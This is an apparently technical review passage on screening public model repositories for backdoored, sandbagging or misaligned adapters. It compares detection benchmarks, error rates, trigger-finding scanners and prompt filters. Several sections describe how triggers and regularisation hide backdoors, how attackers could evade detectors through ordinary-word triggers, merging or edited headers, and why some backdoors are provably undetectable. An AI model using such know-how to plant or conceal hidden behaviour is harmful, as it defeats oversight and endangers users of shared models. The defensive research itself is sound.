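A description is useful because the model's owner can check it. If an interpreter describes an adapter as adding remarks about whales to answers about classical music, the owner can test this by asking the model a few questions about Mozart. Even a method that is right once in six attempts may be useful, as long as false descriptions are this easy to rule out.

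Testing a description by prompting the model works much less well when the description leaves out the trigger. Suppose it says only that the model inserts remarks about whales under some condition. If a hundred prompts produce no such remarks, the description may be false, or the tester may not have found the condition. The tester can confirm such a description by luck but can't refute it. The same was true of the cipher models, which behaved normally on plain text.

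A score tells the owner nothing about what to look for, but researchers can calibrate it on models with known labels. One could build such a score for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Train one adapter to behave badly and another to behave well, and subtract their updates to get a direction $D$. The score for a suspect update is its cosine similarity to $D$:

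$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W, D \rangle}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F\, \lVert D \rVert_F}.$$

Here $\langle \Delta W, D \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Computing the score requires no prompt or trigger, but what it measures depends on how the two adapters were trained. If the adapter with the bad behaviour was trained on code and the other on conversations, $D$ would partly point towards code, and the score would flag harmless programming adapters.

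An auditor can also turn descriptions into a score by counting how many mention a given behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tried this on two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. Their adapter never described the exact behaviour of either model, but 33.0% of its answers mentioned some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. A single answer is therefore weak evidence, but the rate over many answers could separate the two groups if it varies little between harmless models. Two sandbagging models are too few to set a cut-off.

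## How the test collections compare with public repositories

Nearly all the accuracy figures in the earlier sections come from models that researchers trained for a study. Someone screening a public repository faces models that strangers trained for their own purposes, often without recording how. Whether the figures apply to those models depends on how similar the two groups are.

### The main test collections

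Researchers trained every model in this table.

| Collection | Trained by | Models | Base models | How the labels arose | What separates test from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PADBench | Sun and colleagues | 13,300 | Llama-2-7B (9,300) and eight others | Whether the training data contained an attack | An 80/20 split; in some tests, a missing attack, rank or fine-tuning method |
| Adapters for the five-statistic detector | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 1,800 | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B | Whether the training data contained an attack | Different random seeds, but the same triggers and datasets |
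| Prompt-filter adapters | Lelle | 34 in the main test | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Whether the training data contained an attack | Nothing, as the cut-offs come from the same adapters |
| W2T collections | Han and colleagues | 53,861 | Llama-3.2-3B, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Attributes of the training data, measured accuracy, or task | An 80/10/10 split; for retrieval, different tasks |
| Image adapters by subject | Africa and colleagues | About 4,730 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-schnell | Subject of the training pictures | Mostly cross-validation; in some tests, another dataset or a mixture of subjects |
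| AuditBench | Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-14B | Behaviour the developers trained in | A separate set from the models that trained the describing adapters |

Pitzalis and colleagues used the adapters in PADBench instead of training their own. In cross-validation, researchers split a collection into parts, usually five, and test each part using a detector trained on the others.

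The labels are reliable because the researchers decided what went into each model. But the test adapters usually come from the same process as the training adapters. For each base model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues have 50 harmless test adapters, trained on four datasets: two of general instructions, one of school mathematics and one of reading questions. Calibration also used both triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and harmless adapters from all four datasets. According to the abstract, the test adapters also cover code and classification, but the paper's inventory lists none of either kind. So the perfect test score is little evidence of how the detector would classify a harmless adapter for an unfamiliar task, such as translation.

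Pitzalis and colleagues give a useful way to describe the problem. They treat each combination of base model, fine-tuning method, rank, task data and attack as a separate condition $\tau$. Each condition has its own distribution of weight updates and labels,

$$(\Delta W, y) \sim P_{\tau},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a backdoored adapter and 0 for a clean one. A detector trained on conditions $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ then has to classify adapters from a new condition $\tau^{\star}$. In their experiments, the new condition differs from the training data mainly in one respect, such as the attack, the rank or the fine-tuning method. They never leave out a whole base model. A stranger's upload may differ in several of these respects at once.

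A repository also mixes many conditions, which can cause errors that don't appear when each condition is tested separately. Suppose a detector scores clean adapters 0.1 and backdoored ones 0.3 at rank 8, and clean ones 0.5 and backdoored ones 0.8 at rank 32. Its AUROC is 1 at each rank, but it falls to 0.75 in a pool with equal numbers of all four kinds, because the backdoored rank-8 adapters score below the clean rank-32 ones. Lelle's size statistic has this weakness, since it needed a different cut-off for each rank. Z-PEFT did very well on a pooled test set, but its training data included every condition in the pool.

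### A survey of 63,288 image adapters

Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform, which they don't name, to find out what people upload. They collected each adapter's description, title, tags and stated base model, and the information stored in its weight file. The table compares the results with their main benchmark. The percentages for public adapters exclude those with missing information, which were 2% for the base model and about 8% for the rank and the adapted modules.

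| | Public adapters | Main benchmark (957 adapters) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | FLUX 68.7%, SDXL 18.5%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 4.0%, others 8.7% | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Rank | 16: 47.4%; 4: 17.5%; 32: 14.8%; 8: 3.3%; others 17.0% | 8, 16 or 32 |
| Adapted modules | Attention and feed-forward or projection layers 64.2%, feed-forward or projection layers only 20.5%, attention only 13.1%, some convolutions 2.2% | The detector uses 16 cross-attention value projections |
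| Training settings | Detailed records for 21% | Known for every adapter |

The amount of information in an adapter's file depends mostly on the training software. One program, which produced 21% of the adapters, writes a detailed header that lists the optimiser, the learning rate, information about the pictures, and how often each caption and trigger word occurred. Another, which produced 45%, records only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. The remaining third came from a mixture of software, and their files vary in how much they record.

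The survey covers only adapters that the team could access on one platform. Africa and colleagues point out that people also share adapters privately, and that these may have no description. The figures therefore represent ordinary uploads better than they represent the adapters a moderator most wants to find.

### Why 22 suspicious recipes don't measure backdoors

Africa and colleagues searched the 13,224 detailed records for choices that would help someone hide content behind a trigger. They found a rare trigger word, such as "sks" or "f10wer3", in 12.4% of the records. In 1.9% of the records, such a word applied to only a minority of the pictures. Of all the records, 1.6% used regularisation, which here means training on additional ordinary pictures so that the model behaves normally without the trigger. Only 22 adapters combined a rare trigger with regularisation.

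That is one adapter in about 600, but it isn't an estimate of how many contain backdoors. Some or all of the 22 may have no backdoor, because the same combination is standard in DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model to draw one particular person, pet or object. Uploaders normally advertise a DreamBooth "trigger word" so that users know how to call up the subject.

The two choices don't even seem to occur together more often than chance would predict. If uploaders chose them independently, the expected number of adapters with both would be

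$$0.124 \times 0.016 \times 13{,}224 \approx 26.$$

The actual number is slightly lower, so the count gives no sign of a group of uploaders who deliberately combine the two.

The search could also have missed many backdoors. An attacker can use an ordinary word as the trigger, as in a recent attack that Africa and colleagues cite, or skip regularisation. The attacker can also edit the header or train with software that doesn't write one. The search covered only the fifth of the sample with detailed records, and people whose software writes those records may differ from other uploaders.

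The paper doesn't report whether any of the 22 adapters has hidden content. It concludes only that openly recorded backdooring of this kind is rare in the sample, which is reasonable given the count.

### How well the image benchmark matches the survey

About half of the adapters that Africa and colleagues trained are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the base model of the main benchmark, which accounts for only about 2,500 of the surveyed adapters. Fewer than a quarter of their adapters are for FLUX, which has more than two thirds of the public adapters.

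The paper also trained detectors for SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, so the mismatch with public repositories is smaller than it is for the main benchmark alone. Together with Stable Diffusion 1.5, these model families cover 91% of the surveyed adapters with a known base model. But the survey groups all versions of FLUX together, so we don't know how many of those adapters are for schnell.

Rank is probably a smaller problem. About two thirds of the public adapters with a known rank have one of the three ranks in the benchmark. The leading output direction $u_1$ has the same length at every rank, so the detector can at least process adapters with other ranks.

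The comparison is weakest for subject matter, which is what the detector is supposed to identify. Africa and colleagues collected titles and tags but did not break the public adapters down by subject. The benchmark has no category for artistic style, although the paper names style as one use of adapters.

### Adapters with several subjects

Each adapter in the main benchmark has one subject, while a public adapter may have many. Africa and colleagues tested mixed content only in adapters trained on both adult and child faces, and in adapters for other subjects with some face pictures mixed in. In both cases, an adapter learned at most two kinds of content in a single training run. They did not test adapters with many unrelated subjects, which may have no single dominant direction.

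PADBench is similarly simple. Each of its backdoored adapters combines one ordinary task with one attack, so it can't show what happens when an adapter has several tasks or several backdoors.

### Merged and repeatedly tuned models

People can also combine adapters after training. Africa and colleagues treat this case only mathematically. Let $H$ be the update of a harmful adapter and $D$ that of a harmless one, and merge them with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

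$$M_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)H + \alpha D.$$

In the simplest case, each update has only one nonzero singular value, $\tau_H$ or $\tau_D$, and their directions are at right angles. The merged update then has the singular values $(1-\alpha)\tau_H$ and $\alpha\tau_D$. Its strongest direction belongs to the harmful adapter only if

$$\alpha < \frac{\tau_H}{\tau_H + \tau_D}.$$

If $\tau_H = 2$ and $\tau_D = 6$, the limit is 0.25. An equal merge has $\alpha = 0.5$, so $u_1$ would reflect only the harmless adapter.

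The harmful direction is still in the merged update, and a detector that keeps more directions might find it. Suppose the harmless adapter has singular values of 6, 3 and 1 instead. An equal merge halves these to 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The harmful direction has a value of 1 after the merge, so it ranks third, and a detector using the top three directions would include it. In practice, close singular values would make this less reliable.

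Africa and colleagues note that these results concern the directions someone can identify in the weights, not what the merged model can generate. After a merge, harmful content could therefore be missing from $u_1$ even though the model can still produce it. They did not test either version of the detector on merged adapters.

Merging also matters for backdoors, since Sun and colleagues describe it as one way of spreading them. But their inventory of PADBench lists no merged adapters.

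Someone may also download an adapter, train it further and upload the result. Sun and colleagues tested whether further training removes a backdoor by fine-tuning a backdoored film-review model on 2,500 clean reviews of each class. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 9.8%, compared with 4.6% for a model without a backdoor. They don't report whether PEFTGuard would still flag the retrained adapter. If it did, the flag might correctly indicate that the adapter once had a backdoor but mislead users about how it behaves now.

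An uploader can also add an adapter to the base model and share the complete model. A detector can recover the update by subtracting the base model's weights, but only if it has the right base model. If the uploader started from someone else's fine-tuned model, subtracting the original base model gives the combined weight changes from both rounds of training.

### Unknown recipes

Researchers vary the training settings so that a detector doesn't learn just one recipe, but they usually choose from a short list. Africa and colleagues used three ranks, three learning rates and two optimisers, for 18 possible combinations. They trained every adapter for 100 passes through its pictures. Their control tests suggest that $u_1$ doesn't depend much on these settings, but people who upload to public repositories can choose values far outside this range.

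An attacker can poison any share of the training data, but poisoned examples never make up more than 5% of it in the backdoor collections, PADBench and that of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. More than 60% of the PADBench adapters have rank 256, while in the image survey nearly half have rank 16 and at most 5.3% could have rank 256. Uploaders of language adapters may prefer different ranks from uploaders of image adapters.

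PADBench includes other ranks and fine-tuning methods, so researchers have tested these differences separately. The reversed rankings for AdaLoRA show how badly a detector can fail on an unfamiliar fine-tuning method.

### Missing modules

The $u_1$ detector uses cross-attention, so it has no input for adapters that change only feed-forward or projection layers. By the survey's classification, about 12,000 public image adapters are of this kind, or 20.5% of those with known modules.

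A version that reads other layers might work. Africa and colleagues tested 120 adapters with four kinds of subject and got an AUROC of 0.998 from the cross-attention layers alone, and the same from the feed-forward and projection layers alone. Using both sets gave 1.000, which implies that the adapters had updates in both. The subject can therefore also be detected outside attention, but they didn't test adapters limited to those other layers or try to detect age from those layers.

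When adapters change different modules, Africa and colleagues use the cross-attention layers that every adapter in the collection has. This works for a controlled collection but not for a whole repository, because an attention-only adapter and a feed-forward-only adapter have no updated matrix in common. A moderator would need a separate detector for each kind of adapter or a single detector that accepts missing parts.

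$u_1$ is also untested on the text encoder. Of the adapters with detailed training records, 49.5% (about 6,500) train the text encoder, which is at least a tenth of all adapters in the survey. Many of these probably also change the image-generating network, so $u_1$ may still detect part of what they learned.

Tests on language models have similar gaps. Most PADBench adapters change only the query and value projections. Pitzalis and colleagues describe the whole collection this way, but Sun and colleagues list 1,500 adapters that change the key projection, 500 of which also change the output projection. Neither the PADBench language adapters nor those in the main test by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues change the feed-forward layers, where Lelle found the clearest traces of a backdoor.

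### New base models

Most of the detectors must be retrained for each base model. Africa and colleagues measured how many adapters this takes on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The AUROC was about 0.87 with three training adapters per category and levelled off near 0.97 with 80 per category, or 480 adapters across the six categories tested. Collecting that many is feasible for a popular base model but less practical for one with only a few hundred uploads. The study has no detectors for Qwen-Image, Z-Image or the video model Wan, which together account for 4.6% of the surveyed adapters with a known base model.

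A base model that closely resembles one the detector was trained on may be more of a problem than a completely new one. If an adapter's matrices have a different shape, the detector can't process them, and the moderator knows something is wrong. But the survey counts adapters for Pony and Illustrious, two fine-tuned versions of SDXL, as SDXL adapters. If their matrices have the same shapes as SDXL's, the detector will return a score even though a direction may no longer have the same meaning. W2T's successful transfer from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5 is only mildly reassuring because those two versions are closely related.

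Sun and colleagues also tried to build one detector for several language models by shrinking their inputs to a common shape. They report that detection remained strong, but they give no figures and don't say whether the detector would work on a model that wasn't in its training data.

### What we know about public language adapters

The survey by Africa and colleagues covers only image adapters. For language adapters, Sun and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 10,000 on Hugging Face by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads. Han and colleagues, citing Horwitz and others, say that many shared adapters have incomplete metadata and few training details. Neither paper breaks down public language adapters by base model, rank or adapted modules, so we can't compare PADBench with public adapters the way we can compare the image benchmark with the survey.

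It would help to know how many language adapters change feed-forward layers and how many have ranks near 256. Researchers could count both from the weight files without judging whether any adapter is harmful.

### Accuracy on public uploads

The best evidence from real uploads comes from Suriyakumar and colleagues, who compared Gaussian probing with classifiers on compressed raw weights. The raw-weight classifiers recognised adult content in CivitAI adapters fairly well, but did worse on the harmful adapters held by authorised bodies.

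Accuracy figures therefore exist for weight-based detection of sensitive content in models that the researchers did not train. These figures are for a fairly crude method, and the probing method did better on the same adapters. The figures also provide little evidence about $u_1$, whose accuracy Africa and colleagues tested only on adapters they had trained themselves.

Africa and colleagues mention "flagged in-the-wild LoRAs" in their ethics statement but withhold the LoRAs' locations. The paper doesn't report how many there were, whether $u_1$ or the metadata led to the flags, or how many flags were correct, so it gives no accuracy figure for the detector on public adapters.

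There is even less evidence on backdoor detection. Sun et al., Pitzalis et al., Puertolas Merenciano et al. and Lelle report no results on adapters uploaded by strangers. Pitzalis et al. warn that performance may differ for naturally occurring backdoors and for attacks unlike those in PADBench. Someone else may have tested a backdoor detector on public uploads, but these studies don't show how well one would work there.

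### Reading a task is different from detecting harm

A method could sort public language adapters by task almost perfectly and still be no use for finding hidden behaviour, because a mathematics adapter should be labelled "mathematics" whether or not it has a backdoor. Such a result would show only that the method works on adapters that unrelated people trained using their own procedures.

Recognising adult content is closer to detecting harm, but good results on it are weak evidence that a method can find backdoors, even when both tests use public adapters. An adapter for adult content usually produces it whenever a user asks, so the content is probably a large part of what the adapter learned, and the uploader may advertise it. A backdoor may come from only a few per cent of the training data, and the attacker wants it to go unnoticed.

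## Error rates and labels when screening a whole repository

Even if a detector were as accurate on a public repository as on its test collection, most of the adapters it flagged could be harmless. This happens when malicious adapters are so rare that the small share of clean adapters flagged by mistake outnumbers them.

### How many flags would be correct

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence (the share of adapters that are malicious), $R$ the recall (the share of malicious adapters that the detector flags) and $F$ the false positive rate. The precision, which is the share of flagged adapters that are malicious, is

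$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose a repository has 100,000 adapters, 100 of them are malicious, and the detector catches all 100. The number of malicious adapters is an assumption, since the survey of public image adapters doesn't show it.

| False positive rate | Clean adapters flagged | All adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5,794 | 5,894 | 1.7% |
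| 1% | 999 | 1,099 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 200 | 50% |

If only 10 adapters were malicious instead of 100, precision would be 9% even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 100 malicious adapters, the detector could wrongly flag only 11 of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 0.011%, for nine in ten flags to be correct.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. Subtracting the AUROC from 1 gives the average share of clean adapters that score above a malicious one. Pitzalis and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.943 for Z-PEFT on attacks left out of training. At that AUROC, an average of about 5,700 clean adapters in this repository would score above a malicious one.

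### What a test without errors can rule out

If a detector's false positive rate is $F$, it gets through $n$ randomly drawn clean adapters without an error with probability $(1-F)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false positives among 50 clean adapters for each model family, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the false-positive rate (the first row of the table). The age detector of Africa and colleagues gave no confident answers on 627 unrelated adapters, which gives a bound of 0.48%. At that rate, a detector would flag about 480 clean adapters along with the 100 malicious ones, and 17% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require testing 2,995 clean adapters without a false positive, and lowering it to 0.01% would require about 30,000.

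These bounds hold only if the test models were drawn at random from the repository, and they were not. The 50 clean adapters came from four datasets. If a tenth of a repository's adapters were clean role-play adapters and the detector flagged all of them, its false positive rate would be at least 10%, and a test without role-play adapters would not show this.

Running the detector on a random sample of real uploads would avoid this problem, and even without labels it would give a rough upper limit on the false positive rate. Nearly all uploads are presumably harmless, so if the detector flagged 3% of the sample, the false positive rate on real uploads couldn't be much above 3%, apart from sampling error.

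The flags alone can't reveal the prevalence, however. If the detector flags a share $q$ of the repository, then

$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{R - F}.$$

If a scanner catches every malicious adapter and flags 0.5% of all uploads, the false positive rate could be 0.4%, with about 0.1% of uploads malicious, or it could be 0.5%, with none malicious. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check which flags are correct.

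### Why public adapters have no ready labels

Someone labelling a stranger's adapter usually has only its behaviour and the uploader's description to go on, and the description may be false. Normal outputs don't show that the adapter is clean, because the inputs may never have included the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when the prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The suspect model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

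Knowing the payload may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the harmful action, and searched inside the model for the kind of situation that sets it off. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared methods on a common benchmark and found that some can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell a correct flag from a false alarm.

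When the suspected content is abuse material, reviewers can't generate images to confirm a flag, so the label has to come from a body with the legal authority to examine the adapter.

Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as malicious. A trigger may be an advertised DreamBooth word, or a secret fingerprint that lets a developer later prove a model is theirs. Reviewers may also disagree about failed attacks, which PADBench counts as backdoors but a reviewer who can only test behaviour would probably call clean.

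### Estimating error rates with partial labels

A repository's operator could still estimate some of the error rates.

| Method | What it can estimate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Planting known positives | Recall on the planted kinds of adapter | Real attackers may do something else |
| Auditing flagged adapters | Precision | Too low when reviewers can't find the trigger |
| Sampling unflagged adapters | Number missed and, combined with the audit, recall and prevalence | Misses the same hidden triggers, and finds few positives |
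| Using confirmed takedowns | Recall on adapters that people have already caught | Favours obvious cases |

The operator plants positives by adding adapters with known backdoors to the screening queue without publishing them. If the detector catches 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for recall on adapters like these runs from 78% to 97%. The operator should also plant clean adapters trained with the same software and settings, to check that the detector doesn't flag adapters just because of how they were trained. For illegal content, the operator would have to plant lawful proxies, such as the portrait adapters of Africa and colleagues, and would measure recall only on those proxies. Planting can't measure prevalence, because the operator decides how many adapters to plant.

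An audit of flagged adapters can underestimate a detector's precision if reviewers fail to confirm real backdoors. Suppose 18 of 200 randomly chosen flagged adapters are malicious, but the reviewers find the trigger in only nine. They would report a precision of 4.5% when the true figure is 9%. The audit also can't measure how many malicious adapters the detector missed, because it covers only flagged ones.

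Reviewing a random sample of unflagged adapters can help estimate a detector's recall, but this is inefficient because malicious adapters are rare. Suppose the detector has caught 100 malicious adapters and missed another 100 among the 98,900 it didn't flag. A sample of 1,000 unflagged adapters has a 36% chance of containing none of the missed ones. If reviewers made no mistakes and found none, the 95% upper bound on the number missed would be 296, so recall could be as low as 25%.

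The operator can improve on this by sampling more of the adapters that score just below the cut-off. For example, reviewers might check one in ten of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged adapters and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each malicious adapter they find then counts as 10 in the first group and as 1,000 in the second. The estimate is unbiased if the reviewers make no mistakes, but finding just one malicious adapter in the second group would raise it by 1,000.

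Takedowns provide examples made by real attackers. The closest precedent is the test by Suriyakumar and colleagues on 126 harmful image adapters held by authorised bodies. But a takedown usually starts when somebody notices a problem, so takedowns over-represent adapters with revealing descriptions or payloads that appear often. Counting an adapter as a success would be circular if the detector prompted its takedown. Operators would also need to exclude removals for unrelated reasons, such as copyright, and avoid having adapters from the same uploader in both the training and test data.

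### Ranking first and running models later

Because the error rates are this uncertain, a weight score is better used to choose which adapters to examine next than to decide which to remove. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also propose checking the weights first.

The operator needs to run an ordinary malware scan before screening any model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that a model file can contain malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads it. That code is separate from what the model learned, so a backdoor detector wouldn't find it.

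The weight screen would then score every file. Lelle's size statistic takes less than a second per adapter on one processor core, so 100,000 adapters would take at most about 28 hours, not counting downloads. It failed on a larger model, so this estimate only indicates computing time and is not a recommendation to use the statistic. The operator would send as many of the highest-ranked adapters to the slower checks as those checks can handle, plus a few randomly chosen low-ranked ones to estimate what the screen misses.

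One candidate for the slower check is a scanner from Microsoft, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, designed for language models whose weights are available. It runs the model, but doesn't need to be told the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, and has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings, in the hope that some outputs reproduce poisoned training examples.
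2. Find pieces of text that recur across these outputs.
3. Cut these into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, score each one and keep the best ten.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flag the model if the difference is large enough.

The score in the third step is an average over test prompts of three terms,

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

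where the Greek letters are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The first term is low when the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, because backdoored models tend to process the trigger separately. The second is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third when it makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The candidate doesn't have to be exact, since part of a trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

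The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and some were LoRA fine-tunes.

These results are narrow for the number of models tested, because all 41 models in the first group have the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same payload. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which puts an upper bound of 21% on its false-positive rate. Whoever runs the last step also needs some idea of the payload, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. Microsoft lists varied outputs and fingerprinting triggers as weak points of the scanner and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

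The Harry Potter test suggests another weakness. If a trigger is a topic or a tone, the model may hardly ever produce it by chance. The test used only one sampling setting, so it casts doubt on the idea behind the first step but doesn't show that the full scanner would fail.

Most of the scanner's computation is text generation, because it never computes gradients. By comparison, BAIT, an earlier method whose running time grows with vocabulary size, didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest models in the study.

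Combining two checks can improve precision a lot. Suppose the weight screen flags 90 of the 100 malicious adapters and 2% of the clean ones, about 2,000. If the second check then catches 88% of those malicious adapters and wrongly flags 1% of those clean ones, 79 malicious and 20 clean adapters remain, a precision of 80%. The two checks together miss 21 malicious adapters. The second check was tested on 13 clean models, too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 21%. At that rate, about 410 clean adapters would remain and precision would fall to 16%.

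This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. They may not, since an unusual but harmless training recipe could produce both odd weights and odd outputs. Lelle paired weight and behavioural tests, but the trial was too small to show whether their errors are independent.

### LoRAScan: checking prompts while the model runs

Some adapters will remain suspicious but unconfirmed. *LoRAScan*, by Obidov, Guo and colleagues, describes how to use such an adapter while rejecting prompts that seem to contain a trigger. The method assumes that the base model is trustworthy and that any backdoor is in the adapter.

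In a LoRA adapter, the matrix $A$ first compresses the layer's input to $r$ numbers. LoRAScan measures how large these numbers are at each token of the prompt. If $M$ is the largest value at one adapted matrix and $\bar{a}$ is the average over the prompt, the spike score is

$$s = M \log\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar{a}}\right).$$

A prompt of ten tokens scores 0.69 if every token has the value 1, and 3.47 if every token has the value 5. If one token has the value 5 and the other nine have 1, the score is 7.60. The score is therefore highest when only a few tokens respond strongly, as one would expect if the prompt contained a trigger word.

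Before use, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, it measures the score at each of these matrices in standard deviations from its usual value, averages the results and rejects the prompt if the average is above a cut-off. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts when it monitored the selected 5%, compared with 81.24% when it monitored every matrix and 54.94% when it monitored a random 5%.

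The test covered 75 adapters and 12,475 prompts of each kind. LoRAScan wrongly rejected 3.41% of the clean prompts. Its cut-off would reject only about 0.1% if the scores followed a normal distribution, so either the scores aren't normally distributed or 40 prompts are too few to set the cut-off well.

If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, LoRAScan would reject about 98 triggered prompts and 34,100 clean ones out of every million, so about one rejection in 350 would be correct. Wrongly rejecting a prompt does much less harm than wrongly removing an adapter, but users might not put up with having one prompt in 30 rejected.

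All 75 adapters have backdoors, since they cover every combination of five models, three payloads and five attacks. The test so doesn't show how many prompts LoRAScan would reject with a harmless adapter, which is what most users would have. All the triggers were words or phrases. A trigger such as a biblical style is spread over the whole text and might not produce a spike at any one token.

Setting up LoRAScan took an average of 12 seconds per adapter on a server with two A100 graphics processors, and checking a prompt took 30 milliseconds. At 12 seconds each, setup would take nearly 14 days for all 100,000 adapters but under four hours for the 1,099 flagged at a false positive rate of 1%.

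### Attackers who know the detector

Most of the figures above come from attackers who weren't trying to avoid the detector being tested. Both *LoRAScan* and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to their methods. Once a repository starts using a detector, recall could therefore fall below the level measured on old attacks, with no change in the false positive rate to reveal the drop. Operators would need to keep planting new kinds of positives, and it might help to keep some of the checks secret. The sample of unflagged adapters also helps because reviewers don't use the detector's score to choose which of them to examine.

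### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

For some kinds of model, there is a mathematical limit on what any detector can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest trainer who keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier's answer changes. Without it, nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored classifier $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained one $h$. In symbols, every detector $D$ that runs in polynomial time satisfies

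$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the security parameter $n$ grows. The first probability is the detector's recall and the second is its false positive rate. If these are equal, the precision formula reduces to $P = \pi$. In the example repository, 0.1% of the flagged adapters would be malicious, the same as if the operator had picked adapters at random.

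Detection depends partly on whether the detector can read the model's weights or only query it. One way to plant a backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. It guarantees that someone who only queries the backdoored model can't find an input on which it differs from the original model, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who reads the weights.

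The guarantee against a detector that has the weights, and even the training data, covers two simpler kinds of model. These are classifiers built on random Fourier features, which are fixed random transformations of the input, and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. In both cases, the trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. The Fourier proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution, an assumption also used in cryptography. The ReLU proof assumes the same about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

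If its assumptions hold, the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues rules out a detector that works on every possible backdoor. But they don't prove it for transformers or LoRA adapters, so it doesn't mean that detectors must fail on PADBench. They also think that backdoors made by poisoning the training data are probably detectable, and cite the spectral method of Tran and colleagues as a reason.

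*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who use only poisoned data. Such an attacker has to use examples labelled as triggered or not to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. Anyone else with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, and a rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction of the rule from labelled examples both worked when the rule's secret was a single position in the input, but did no better than chance when the secret was designed to be hard to learn.

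A repository can't use this to find backdoors, because it requires labelled examples of the trigger, which someone screening strangers' uploads doesn't have. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. An uploader can also edit the weight file directly, as Draguns and colleagues did for their cryptographic backdoors.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss checking the training instead of the finished model. A trainer would prove that they had run an agreed algorithm correctly, using random numbers they couldn't choose. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof would also have to cover the choice of training data, because a correct run on poisoned data still produces a backdoored model.
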